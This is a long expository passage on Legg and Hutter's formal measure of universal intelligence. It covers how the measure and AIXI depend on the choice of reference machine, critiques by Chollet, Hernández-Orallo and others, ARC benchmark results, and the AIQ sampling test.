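Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that for any environment, there is a universal machine on which the score depends almost entirely on that environment. On this machine, the one-bit program 1 runs the chosen environment, which therefore has a weight of 1/2. Every other program starts with *n* + 1 zeros, followed by a program for an ordinary machine. When *n* is 20, all the other environments together have a weight of less than one in a million.

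Each agent's score is then half its expected reward in the chosen environment, plus less than a millionth, so the ranking follows that reward except where agents are nearly tied. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue outranks every agent that plays chess noticeably worse, however good that agent is at everything else.

Hibbard's construction can also reverse the order of almost any two agents. Suppose two agents act differently after the same history. Some environment rewards only the first agent's action at that point, and another rewards only the second's, as in Leike and Hutter's proof about Pareto optimality. If one universal machine gives half the weight to the first environment and another gives half to the second, the two machines rank the agents in opposite orders. The ranking of any two agents that ever behave differently therefore depends on the choice of universal machine,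 even when one agent is AIXI and the other acts at random.

In the journal version, *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011), Hibbard concluded that the measure is biased without some constraint on the reference machine. He also pointed out that on any machine, a finite number of environments determine all but an arbitrarily small part of every agent's score. Choosing a machine therefore largely means choosing those environments.

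### Priors that keep AIXI from learning

AIXI also needs a reference machine, because it weights its hypotheses by a universal prior. In their paper on bad universal priors, Leike and Hutter constructed two priors that make AIXI behave badly. Both count as universal because they give every computable environment some positive weight, however small.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs an "indifference prior" for an agent that cares only about its first *m* steps. The machine reads the first *m* bits of every program as a key, with one bit for each step. Where the key has a 1, the machine flips the agent's action from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 before the environment receives it. All keys have the same weight, so AIXI expects each action to be flipped with probability one half, and nothing it does changes its expected reward. Every policy is then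 optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. If the intelligence measure uses the same machine, every agent gets the same score.

Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural. It has no programs of *m* bits or fewer, and the result no longer holds if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

Their "dogmatic prior" doesn't need a limited lifetime. It starts from any computable policy π, such as always playing 0. As long as the agent follows π, an environment ν behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ. After the first departure from π, ν pays zero forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The new prior combines the two, using a small number ε:

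$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal prior, because ξ is part of it and gives every computable environment some weight.

If ε is 0.01, ν has a hundred times the weight of ξ, so AIXI assigns a probability of about 99% to being in ν. As long as AIXI follows π, ν and ξ give the same probabilities to everything it might observe, so its observations don't change these odds.

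If AIXI follows π at a given step, it can expect at least what π would earn in the ordinary mixture. If it departs from π, it gets nothing with a probability of about 99%, and otherwise gets at most the maximum, which Leike and Hutter set at 1. Departing is therefore worth less than 0.01, so AIXI follows π as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

AIXI could find out whether the threat is real only by departing from the policy, and it calculates that this isn't worth the risk. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI stick to any computable policy in this way. The agent that alternated forever in the modified version of Stay was stuck for a similar reason.

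AIXI does stop following π if its expected future reward under π falls below ε, since it then has little to lose. But we can choose ε small enough to keep AIXI on π for any given number of steps, even if it receives no reward. If by then discounting has made the remaining rewards negligible, leaving π makes almost no difference.

Leike and Hutter describe how a dogmatic prior would affect AIXI in ordinary tasks. Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and the policy π gets every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. When choosing among slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that pays something on average. An agent that maximizes only its next reward still predicts the sequence successfully because, in their words, it is "so hedonistic that no threat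 of hell can deter it".

With ε at 0.01, the constant is about seven bits, the extra length needed to imitate the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one. That would raise the limit on a predictor's errors only slightly, but it can make AIXI play 0 forever.

### Scores at both extremes

Leike and Hutter then applied this to Υ in a result titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid". If the measure uses an ordinary machine, but AIXI has a dogmatic prior for a computable policy that does almost as badly as possible, AIXI copies that policy. Its score can therefore be arbitrarily close to the minimum.

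They got a similar result by keeping AIXI the same and changing the measure. Suppose the new measure assigns a weight of 0.99 to an environment that gives zero reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and the maximum reward forever if it is any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts with a different action and then acts at random scores at least 0.99.

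If the measure uses a dogmatic prior, it favours the policy that prior was built around. Leike and Hutter showed that any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some universal prior.

Each of these results needs its own prior. None contradicts the earlier result that AIXI has the highest possible Υ, because that result assumes that AIXI and the measure use the same machine. No single machine gives every computable policy a score near the maximum and AIXI a score near the minimum, since AIXI built on that machine would have the highest score.

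Some machines also leave a large gap in the scale. Suppose a machine gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment that pays either the maximum reward or nothing forever, depending on the agent's first action. Every agent with a fixed first action then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. Because the score depends almost entirely on that one action, Υ is a poor measure of intelligence on such a machine.

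Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no remaining optimality property that is both nontrivial and independent of the reference machine, and they call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence.

### Contrived machines and ordinary ones

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) argues from these results that claims about the performance of software alone are subjective. It compares AIXI to software and the reference machine to the interpreter that runs it. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) suggests that there could be no correlation between how simple something is on a given machine and how well a preference for simplicity works in practice.

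The comparison with an interpreter is fair, but the claim about correlation goes well beyond the theorems. Leike and Hutter proved that universal machines with these effects exist, but not that the machines people would ordinarily choose have them. We also cannot say that most machines are harmless, because "most" has no clear meaning here without a way to assign probabilities to machines.

There is little evidence on how the ranking changes between ordinary reference machines. Legg and Hutter wrote that the order of their simple agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine, but they gave no calculation. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tested several agents on one machine based on BF, a minimal programming language, and got much the same results after minor changes to the machine. They describe this as a single data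 point, though they find it encouraging that this was the first machine they tried.

Legg and Hutter suggested excluding contrived machines by limiting state-symbol complexity, which depends on how many internal states and symbols a machine has. A tight limit would rule out Müller's second machine, which has to store a million random bits. Leike and Hutter consider a related rule that requires short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and some standard one. This would exclude indifference priors for long lifetimes, because their translators can need as many bits as the agent's lifetime has steps.

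Dogmatic priors are harder to exclude. With ε at 0.01, the translator in one direction is only about seven bits long. In the other direction, it is at most as long as the descriptions of the standard machine, π and ε combined, plus a fixed overhead. If π is "always play 0", its description is very short. A limit on translator length might therefore fail to exclude this prior unless it was very strict. As Leike and Hutter point out, someone also still has to choose the standard machine.

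Even under a strict limit, the ranking could change. In the three-environment example, shortening one program by four bits changed which of the fixed agents came first.

### The search for a natural machine

Müller tried to assign probabilities to the machines themselves, based on the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. His second machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single 1, but the ordinary machine must first read about a million particular bits to imitate the second.

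He turned this into a random walk. After reading one bit, a universal machine treats the rest of its input as some machine would, possibly a different one. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, the walk moves there. If both do, a coin toss decides. If the walk eventually visited each machine a fixed share of the time, those shares would be the machines' probabilities, and the natural machines would be the ones it visited often. The complexity of a string could then be computed from an average over all machines, without having to choose one.

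Müller proved that no such shares exist. He constructed an infinite chain of universal machines in which the probability of moving from one machine to the next approaches 1 so quickly that the walk may never leave the chain. He compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine imitates many slightly modified copies of itself.

He also found a more general obstacle. Suppose every machine's output goes through the same computable relabelling, for example one that swaps 0s and 1s. This changes the machines but not the lengths of the programs they need to imitate one another, so a method based on those lengths cannot rank the original machines above the relabelled ones. If the probabilities existed, infinitely many strings would share the same probability, which is possible only if it is zero.

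Müller gives the example of a gas, whose state can be described by listing the particles' positions before their velocities or their velocities first. Because every description requires some choice like this, he believes every attempt to get rid of the constant must fail.

Müller's argument makes it very unlikely that pure mathematics can single out one machine. Facts about the world could still make some machines more reasonable choices than others. He found restricted sets of machines for which the random walk settles into a stable distribution, but relabelling such a set produces another that works just as well.

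Averaging over machines with chosen weights doesn't remove the problem either. Young proved that if the weights are positive and a program can approximate them from below, an average over all universal machines is a prior of the same kind, so anyone who averages this way has to choose the weights instead of the machine. For prediction, Young's method can at least correct the weights with data, by shifting weight towards machines that predicted earlier sequences well. Its average extra error approaches zero as the number of sequences grows. But an agent that avoids the tests it needs doesn't collect the data for this correction.

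### Training before the test

Legg and Veness claim, without proof, that very powerful agents such as AIXI will score high on any reference machine if they can train on sample environments before the test. If AIXI and the measure use the same machine, AIXI comes first by definition and needs no training. If the machines differ, whether the claim holds depends on which machine is contrived and how the training works.

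Suppose AIXI has an ordinary prior, but the measure gives nearly all the weight to an environment in which the action AIXI would take first leads to zero reward forever. If training consists of separate trials, nearly all of them will be in this environment. Training should then work well, because AIXI would earn nothing in the first trial and could start the next with a different action, with little to lose. But if training is one uninterrupted run, AIXI can't recover from its first action.

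With a dogmatic prior, however, AIXI follows π during training for the same reason it does afterwards, so training gives it no evidence about what would happen if it departed from π. A trainer could force it to depart, and if any reward followed, AIXI could rule out the environment that gives zero reward forever after a departure.

Training would not help against every dogmatic prior. With a small change to Leike and Hutter's construction, the environment can allow any action for the first million steps and give zero reward forever only if the agent later departs from the prescribed policy. Training for fewer than a million steps can't provide evidence against this environment. The same change works for any other number of steps, so for any fixed amount of training, there is a universal prior against which it doesn't help. Legg and Veness may be right about reasonable machines, but their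 claim is false if it covers every universal machine and AIXI can have any universal prior.

Leike and Hutter suggest making the agent explore more, as BayesExp does. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal whichever reference machine supplies its prior, but its Υ can still be low on some machines, because a machine can put nearly all the weight on an environment that gives zero reward forever after BayesExp's first action.

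### Machines modelled on the world

Another option is to choose the machine for a purpose, because, as Legg and Veness explain, the choice would affect which abilities count. A machine similar to the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments with compact descriptions in terms of lists, while one similar to Prolog would favour environments built on logical rules. A very simple machine would favour small abstract problems, like those in some IQ tests. They suggest that a complex machine should resemble the real world, so that an environment's weight reflects how likely an agent is to encounter it. A moderately complex machine might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. They used a simple machine for their first tests because a realistic one is far harder to develop.

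Hibbard proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations. Short programs would then often produce smooth responses to an agent's actions, as many physical systems do. Agents could then learn from similar situations as well as identical ones. He also proposed a minimum program length, so that a few very short programs could not dominate the score, and a maximum, to keep the number of environments finite.

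These proposals would deal with the worst cases, because nobody trying to model the world would give half the weight to a trap for AIXI. But they make the score depend on someone's judgement about which features of the world matter and how to encode them, so two careful designers could still rank two similar agents differently. Hibbard accepts that judgement has a role, and argues that whether a measure is useful depends on how its weights abstract from our world.

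Legg has since moved in the same direction. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he called the reference machine a free parameter and "sort of an unresolved part of the whole problem". He suggested using human intelligence in a human-like environment as the reference, because people understand it, know that it is possible, and have seen how powerfully it affects the world. The machine could then give more weight to the kinds of environments people live in.

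In the same interview, Legg described a practical test for human-level AI that doesn't need a reference machine. A system would have to match people on a broad range of cognitive tasks, and critics would then search for tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. If they found none, he would conclude that the system had probably reached human level.

Basing the weighting on human life makes the result far easier to interpret, but it gives up part of what Legg and Hutter wanted in 2007, a measure that favours no species. Such a weighting would favour agents suited to human surroundings. It could still rank machines above people, since nothing in the formula limits scores to the human level, but the ranking would depend on which human-like environments are included and how much weight each gets.

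The theory defines a separate scale, with its own best possible agent, for each reference machine. The best agent for one machine can rank near the bottom of another machine's scale. *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter wrote with other researchers in 2026, still describes the endpoint of the scale of machine intelligence as theoretically well understood.

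## Disputes over what the formula rewards

If researchers agreed on a reference machine, every agent would have one definite score, but they would still need to justify the weights. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they consider it rational to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski reject this argument. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They point out that simplicity and complexity coexist in nature, where particles combine into galaxies, molecules into mammals, and people into nations.

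They also complain that "simplicity" is vague, but Kolmogorov complexity defines it precisely once people agree on a reference machine. They criticize the economist Milton Friedman for advising scientists to pick one hypothesis from those that fit the evidence without explaining why they should pick only one. That criticism doesn't apply to Υ, which sums over every computable environment.

Dominitz and Manski question whether simple hypotheses deserve more credence at all. Their main example is missing data. In the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey, more than 40% of the answers about income are missing. Researchers often assume that the people who didn't answer resemble those who did. Occam's razor favors this assumption because it is very simple, but the survey contains no evidence for it, and a larger survey with the same response rate wouldn't provide any. If 60% of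 people answer a yes-or-no question and half of them say yes, the true share of yeses could be anything from 30% to 70%, and the data give no reason to prefer the simplest guess, 50%.

### Ranking agents without probabilities

Dominitz and Manski observe that Υ has the form of Bayesian decision theory, which averages results using a probability for each possible state of the world. Two well-known alternatives need no probabilities. Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst-case result, while minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best possible result is smallest. Decision theory doesn't establish any of the three as the most intelligent.

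They can disagree badly. Applied to the three-environment example, they give these results:

| Agent | Υ | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0.00236 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Random | 0.00132 | 0.225 | 0.500 |
| Always plays 0 | 0.00031 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Opens with 0, then adapts | 0.00239 | 0.198 | 0.135 |

The agent that alternates comes second on Υ, first on maximin and last on minimax regret.

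But neither alternative can rank agents over all computable environments. Some environments never give any reward, so every agent's worst result is zero. Others give the full reward for one long sequence of actions and nothing otherwise. For any agent, there is a sequence it is very unlikely to play, so every agent's regret can come arbitrarily close to 1. Dominitz and Manski would consider fewer possibilities. They think intelligence lies largely in specifying a realistic set of possible states, though they admit that "realistic" is vague.

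To cover as wide a range of environments as Legg and Hutter want, the measure must weight them, which gives a modest argument for favoring simple ones. Only finitely many environments have programs below any given length, and the weights must have a finite sum, so any acceptable weighting must give very little weight to environments beyond some level of complexity. That level could be a billion bits, though, so the argument doesn't support halving the weight with each additional bit of program length. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that any probability distribution is a preference for simplicity in some description language, which makes "simplicity" a catch-all term.

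Some practical evidence also supports the razor. According to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), the standard technique of keeping a neural network's internal weights small amounts to a very strong preference for algorithmic simplicity. Neural networks work well on many real tasks, so this preference probably suits our world, but their success doesn't show that it suits computable environments in general.

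### No free lunch

Some critics, including Bruce Edmonds, have argued that David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Roughly, the theorem is that every method does equally well on average if all possible problems count equally.

A program that sees three bits and predicts the fourth is right for exactly eight of the 16 four-bit strings, whatever rule it uses, because each three-bit opening is followed by 0 in one string and by 1 in another. If 0000 and 1111 count three times as much as the other strings, the total weight is 20. A program that predicts 0 after 000 and 1 after 111 then scores 12, whatever it predicts after the other openings, while one that predicts the opposite in both cases scores 8.

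Legg and Hutter reply that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to Υ because their weights are unequal. They are right, but this makes the choice of weights even more important. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet takes the theorem to show that learning from data requires assumptions about the data. Anyone who rejects the simplicity weights has to propose another unequal weighting or accept that, on average, no agent does better than any other.

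### Whether trivial environments dominate

Someone can accept Occam's razor and still think that the measure gives easy environments too much weight. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) argues that people who set tests want hard problems to count more than easy ones, or at least as much. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) still complains that simple, uninteresting environments dominate the measure.

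The objection concerns environments like Alternate, where a very simple habit earns a lot of reward. It doesn't apply to environments that give every agent the same reward, because those don't affect the ranking.

How much these dominate depends partly on how the machine encodes programs. A short program has more weight than a long one, but there are many more long ones. Hernández-Orallo considers a code of 4-bit characters in which one of the 16 characters marks the end of a program. An extra character divides each program's weight by 16 but multiplies the number of programs by 15, so the combined weight of all programs of a given length falls by only 1/16 per character. With 12-bit characters, it falls by 1/4,096.

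Legg and Veness generated 200,000 environment programs in the minimal language BF, discarding those that ran too long or lacked basic instructions. Almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. Programs of fewer than five symbols didn't produce very interesting environments, while many of those with 30 seemed incomprehensible to them. This is only a partial answer, because they counted programs rather than environments, and a long program can describe a trivial environment.

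Hernández-Orallo proposes sorting environments by how hard they are to solve. He defines an environment's difficulty as the length of an acceptable policy plus the logarithm of its running time, using the policy that makes this sum smallest. His intelligence measure averages an agent's results at each level of difficulty and adds up the averages. If all levels count equally, an agent that succeeds at everything up to level 20 scores twice as high as one that stops at level 10.

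Sorting environments by difficulty is closer to what people expect of a test, but it gives up the link to Occam's razor, which was Legg and Hutter's reason for weighting environments by complexity. It still requires weights for the environments within each difficulty level. The higher levels must also count for less, because otherwise an agent that earned the same small amount at every level would have an infinite score.

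### Limited resources

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". According to Chen, 56% of the experts in a 2018 survey agreed with this definition, more than agreed with any of the eight others. Wang emphasizes effort more than outcome, since an intelligent system in his sense makes the best use of what it has but may still fail.

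Legg and Hutter call adding resource limits to the definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". Their example of a rat with human abilities is a good argument against judging intelligence by the resources it uses.

Their other claim, that natural limits on resources need not be stated, fits the informal definition better than the formula. An animal that thinks too slowly can be killed by a predator, but in the formula agent and environment take turns, with no time limit on the agent's turn. A machine that takes a thousand years over each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a second. Υ does reward agents that learn from few observations, which Legg and Hutter describe as a kind of data efficiency, but it does not reward speed or economy of computation.

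They also criticise an intelligence test by Warren Smith that allows only problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time (the class P). If a breakthrough let machines solve harder problems, they argue, those machines would surely be more intelligent. Dominitz and Manski give less weight to computing power. Although an abacus or a computer calculates faster and more accurately than a person, they regard it as just a device that people use.

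Performance and energy use can also be measured separately, as in *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025). The paper starts from Υ but replaces the infinite sum with a weighted score on a finite list of tasks. Separate measures seem better than including energy use in the definition, because a weak system that uses little energy could have the same efficiency score as a powerful one that uses a lot.

### Skill relative to knowledge and experience

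Chollet is concerned with a different kind of efficiency. Developers can "buy" high skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data, and he argues that such skill is no evidence of intelligence. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the test differs from the training. In outline, his measure is

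$$I \sim \operatorname{Avg}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\omega \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

Here ω is the value placed on being good at the task, *GD* is the generalisation difficulty, *P* is prior knowledge and *E* is experience. Chollet defines these using Kolmogorov complexity. Let *S* be the shortest program that is good enough at the task, *B* the system before training, and *T* the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. Writing *K*(*x* | *y*) for the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when given *y*,

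$$P = \frac{K(S) - K(S \mid B)}{K(S)} \qquad GD = \frac{K(S \mid T, B)}{K(S)}$$

Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system already contained. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing when the initial system is combined with the shortest program that fits the training data. Experience is the relevant information the system gains during training, measured on the same scale.

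Suppose the solution is 1,000 bits long. Given the initial system, it takes another 700 bits to specify the solution, so *P* is 0.3. Given *T* as well, it takes only 200, so *GD* is 0.2. A system that reaches the required skill with an *E* of 0.1 scores 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 times the value of the task. One that needs an *E* of 0.5 scores 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times that value, so it counts as half as intelligent on this task, although both end up equally skilled.

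Chollet also gives an example in which the shortest program that fits the training data fails on a new case. The training data label the point −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero", but this mislabels the test point, −0.1, which should be "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. The example shows that handling new situations can require a longer program than fitting past data does. It doesn't refute Legg and Hutter, because their measure gives weight to simple environments, not simple policies.

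The two measures can rank systems in opposite orders, because Υ ranks them by what they achieve, wherever the ability came from. A system with vast built-in knowledge may outperform a fast learner at every task and still score lower on Chollet's measure. Chollet's measure is more useful for predicting how a system will handle tasks its developers did not prepare it for. It shares some of Υ's drawbacks, though, because nobody can compute *K*, and the value of *K* depends on the choice of reference machine. Chollet doesn't present his definition as the only correct one, and says he meant it to guide research and benchmarks.

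### What became of Chollet's measure

Chollet's benchmark, ARC, consists of visual puzzles that are easy for people and require little acquired knowledge. But as Hernández-Orallo notes, running it doesn't involve the formulas. People designed most of the puzzles by hand and used human performance to set the difficulty. AI systems have since achieved high scores on several versions. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best competition score on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

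*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced small games that players have to figure out as they play. The benchmark divides the human baseline number of actions by the number a system takes and squares the result, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level. EconoTimes (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own system.

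Counting actions and tracking cost both preserve part of Chollet's idea. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. But neither measure accounts for what a system knew before the test, which for a language model includes whatever it absorbed from an enormous amount of text. A score near 100% therefore shows that a model can solve unfamiliar games in few moves, but not how it would rank on Chollet's formula. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that a benchmark built around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles more than general intelligence.

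### Look-up tables and the Chinese room

Υ depends only on what an agent does. The philosopher Ned Block objected to judging intelligence this way. He imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in a table. Legg and Hutter accept that the same objection applies to their measure, but answer that they "simply do not care" how an agent works. In their view, a table that succeeds in a huge range of environments has the abilities they want to measure, however inefficient it is.

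In *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, Halmes (2013) offers another defence of tests that ask subjects to continue a sequence. Halmes argues that there are infinitely many sequences, so no table can hold all the answers, and a successful subject must have understood the patterns. This argument rules out a perfect table, but under Legg and Hutter's formula, a large enough table of AIXI's moves can still come as close to AIXI's score as we like.

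Legg and Hutter left open whether some other no-free-lunch theorem might limit how well computable agents can score. Since such a table is computable, the upper limit can be no lower for computable agents in general, though it may well be lower for machines that anyone could build.

Critics can exclude the lookup table only by examining a machine's internal structure. David Dowe proposed that a machine should also need a compressed representation of its subject, and Ricardo Gudwin wanted to examine a system's architecture. But deciding which internal structures count is difficult for a measure meant to cover flies, people and software. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) sides with Legg and Hutter, arguing that a system that relies heavily on memorised answers can still be intelligent if the answers are good enough.

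John Searle's Chinese room raises the same problem about understanding. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following instructions. The replies make sense to Chinese readers, but Searle argues that there is no understanding behind them. Legg and Hutter respond that if understanding affects performance, Υ already measures it in part. If it doesn't, they see no practical reason to care about it and are not sure how anyone could define it. They say the same about consciousness, emotion and free will, without denying that these exist. Ng also separates intelligence from consciousness, giving the example of a program that solves calculus problems better than most people but that few would call conscious.

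This reply is partly a choice about how to use the word "intelligent". Someone who thinks that intelligence requires understanding can agree with everything Legg and Hutter say about performance and still refuse to call the room intelligent. Legg and Hutter's position is strongest for the definition itself, which covers every computable environment. A practical test covers only a few, so a lookup table and a learner might give the same answers in all of them but behave very differently elsewhere. Knowing how the system works would then help to predict what it will do.

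Chen has a related worry that agents can earn reward by luck. In the marshmallow experiment, children could have a marshmallow at once or wait and get more. A child who waited got the same reward whether they had planned ahead or made a lucky mistake. This matters less for Υ, because an agent that waits for no good reason will also wait in environments where waiting reduces its reward. Chen also argues that defining intelligence by reward overrates greedy agents. That may be true when each step is judged separately, but Υ counts total reward, which is why climbing beats resting in Slide.

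### One number for uneven abilities

A single score gives little information about where an agent does well. In the three-environment example, the scores of the alternating agent and the adaptive agent differ by just over 1%, yet the adaptive agent earns three times as much in Stay. Hernández-Orallo describes two agents with equal totals, one better at easy tasks and the other at hard ones. Which agent is preferable depends on its intended use.

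Real abilities can be very uneven. Homing pigeons can learn in 15 to 30 days to classify slides of breast tissue with up to 95% accuracy, and Ng concludes that intelligence is always relative to a particular concept. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but at first did badly on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories tripled its score. Some of the unevenness therefore came from how the test was set up.

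A single number summarizes human intelligence fairly well, because people who are good at one kind of mental test tend to be good at others. Chollet compares this general factor to physical fitness. Fit people do well at many sports, but the human body isn't general in any absolute sense, since it cannot survive on Venus or in most of the universe. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

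Chollet therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale and wants to measure intelligence over the tasks that matter to humans. Legg and Hutter could accept all his examples, since they had wondered whether people would score any higher than some learning algorithms. Chollet disagrees with them about whether a score over all computable environments is worth having. He thinks the value of any range of tasks is subjective, and that human tasks are the only range we can currently assess meaningfully.

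A single number does capture a good deal about the abilities of current language models. Hernández-Orallo gave twelve of them a set of sequence problems and found that their ability on these correlated at 0.76 with an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. But the twelve ranged from very small models to some of the most capable, and almost any two tests would probably agree to some extent over such a wide range. The result is weaker evidence about models that are close in ability, or about systems built in other ways.

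Chen cites critics who raise a similar objection to reward. They doubt that one number can represent desires such as hunger and tiredness, since food is no substitute for sleep. But an agent that has to choose between eating and sleeping makes a trade-off, and a reward can express it, at least if the agent's choices are consistent.

Giving up the single score would also rule out most comparisons. If one agent counted as more intelligent than another only when it did at least as well in every environment, no two agents that ever behave differently could be ranked, because each would do better in some environment. Separate scores for a few broad groups of environments would show some of the unevenness in performance and allow comparisons within each group, but someone would have to choose the groups and the weights inside them.

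## Attempts to turn the definition into a test

Calculating Υ exactly would require the complexity of every computable environment, which no program can find in general, and the agent's expected reward in each one over an interaction that may never end. It would also require excluding every environment whose total reward could exceed 1, and no general procedure can identify these. A practical test therefore has to use a finite set of environments, computable weights and interactions of limited length, and it has to settle on one reference machine.

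### Drawing environments at random

The most direct attempt is the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, which Legg and Veness introduced in 2011. They never calculate a weight. Instead, a computer picks the bits of each program at random, so a program of *n* bits comes up with probability $2^{-n}$, and a plain average over the sample already favours short programs:

$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{V}^{\pi}_{p_i}$$

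Here *N* is the number of programs in the sample, and $\hat{V}$ is the reward the agent collects in one trial with program $p_i$.

Every program for an environment adds to its chance of being drawn, so the weights differ somewhat from those of Υ, which depend only on the shortest program. If an environment has one program of 10 bits and four of 12 bits, its probability is 1/1,024 + 4/4,096, twice what the shortest program alone would give it. Drawing programs this way avoids having to search for the shortest ones.

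The reference machine runs BF, whose eight instructions move left or right along a tape, add or subtract one, read, write, and open or close a loop. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. The test then works as follows:

1. Draw random symbols until the end-of-program symbol comes up. Delete pointless code, such as an addition followed at once by a subtraction, and discard the program if it never reads or never writes.
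2. Put the agent's latest action and its earlier ones on the input tape and run the program. Scale the first symbol it writes to between −100 and +100, and give this to the agent as its reward. The second symbol is the observation.
3. Repeat this for a fixed number of cycles, called an episode. If any cycle takes more than 1,000 computation steps, discard the program.
4. Run the program again with every reward negated.
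5. Average the reward per cycle over all the programs.

The test must have some limit on computation, since no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever stop. About 90% of the programs stay within 1,000 steps. But the limit also excludes environments that need a lot of computation, much like the restriction Legg and Hutter had criticised in Warren Smith's test.

The three-symbol program `,..` reads one input symbol and writes it twice. If that symbol is the agent's latest action, and there are five actions, numbered 0 to 4, with evenly spaced rewards, then action 0 earns −100, action 1 earns −50, and so on up to +100 for action 4. In the negated version, action 0 is the best. An agent that acts at random averages zero in both versions.

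An agent that always plays 4 also averages zero, because it earns +100 in one version and −100 in the other. So does any agent that ignores its rewards, because it behaves identically in both versions and its gains and losses cancel. The agent that plays 1, 0, 1, 0, which did well in the three-environment example, would score zero. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, had suggested zero as a natural baseline for random play. Negation sets that baseline, and it also means that AIQ gives credit only for responding to reward during the test, while Υ also gives credit for fixed habits that happen to suit simple environments.

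Legg and Veness also dropped the cap on total reward, because they had no way to check whether a random program respected it. They chose to count every cycle in an episode equally rather than discount later rewards, because discounting gives the least weight to the cycles when the agent has learned the most.

The result is an estimate. Because every reward is between −100 and 100, the standard error with 10,000 independent programs is at most 1 point, and halving the error takes four times as many programs. To save time, Legg and Veness sampled more heavily from the kinds of program where an agent's results varied most, then corrected the average for the uneven sampling. This made the test about four times as efficient. They also recommended comparing two agents on the same programs, so that neither benefits from an easier sample.

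### Scores and episode length

Legg and Veness tested a random agent and five that learn. Freq ignores observations and usually picks the action with the highest average reward so far. Q(0) is basic Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated future rewards for each action after each observation. Q(λ) also uses each new reward to correct its estimates for earlier steps, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate as well. MC-AIXI, the most elaborate agent, roughly approximates AIXI. It learns to predict the environment from recent history and simulates possible futures before it acts.

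In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order that Legg and Veness expected. The random agent scored zero, and Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI scored progressively higher. All five learning agents scored lower in shorter episodes, which gave them less time to learn. The four simpler learners kept their order, but MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learned more slowly, and early attempts to fix this failed. Its rank therefore depended on episode length, which isn't a setting in Υ because each environment determines when it gives rewards.

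Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, repeated the experiment with new random programs. The table gives his best score for each agent minus the original one, on a scale where a typical MC-AIXI score is between 40 and 50:

| Agent | 1,000 cycles | 10,000 cycles | 100,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
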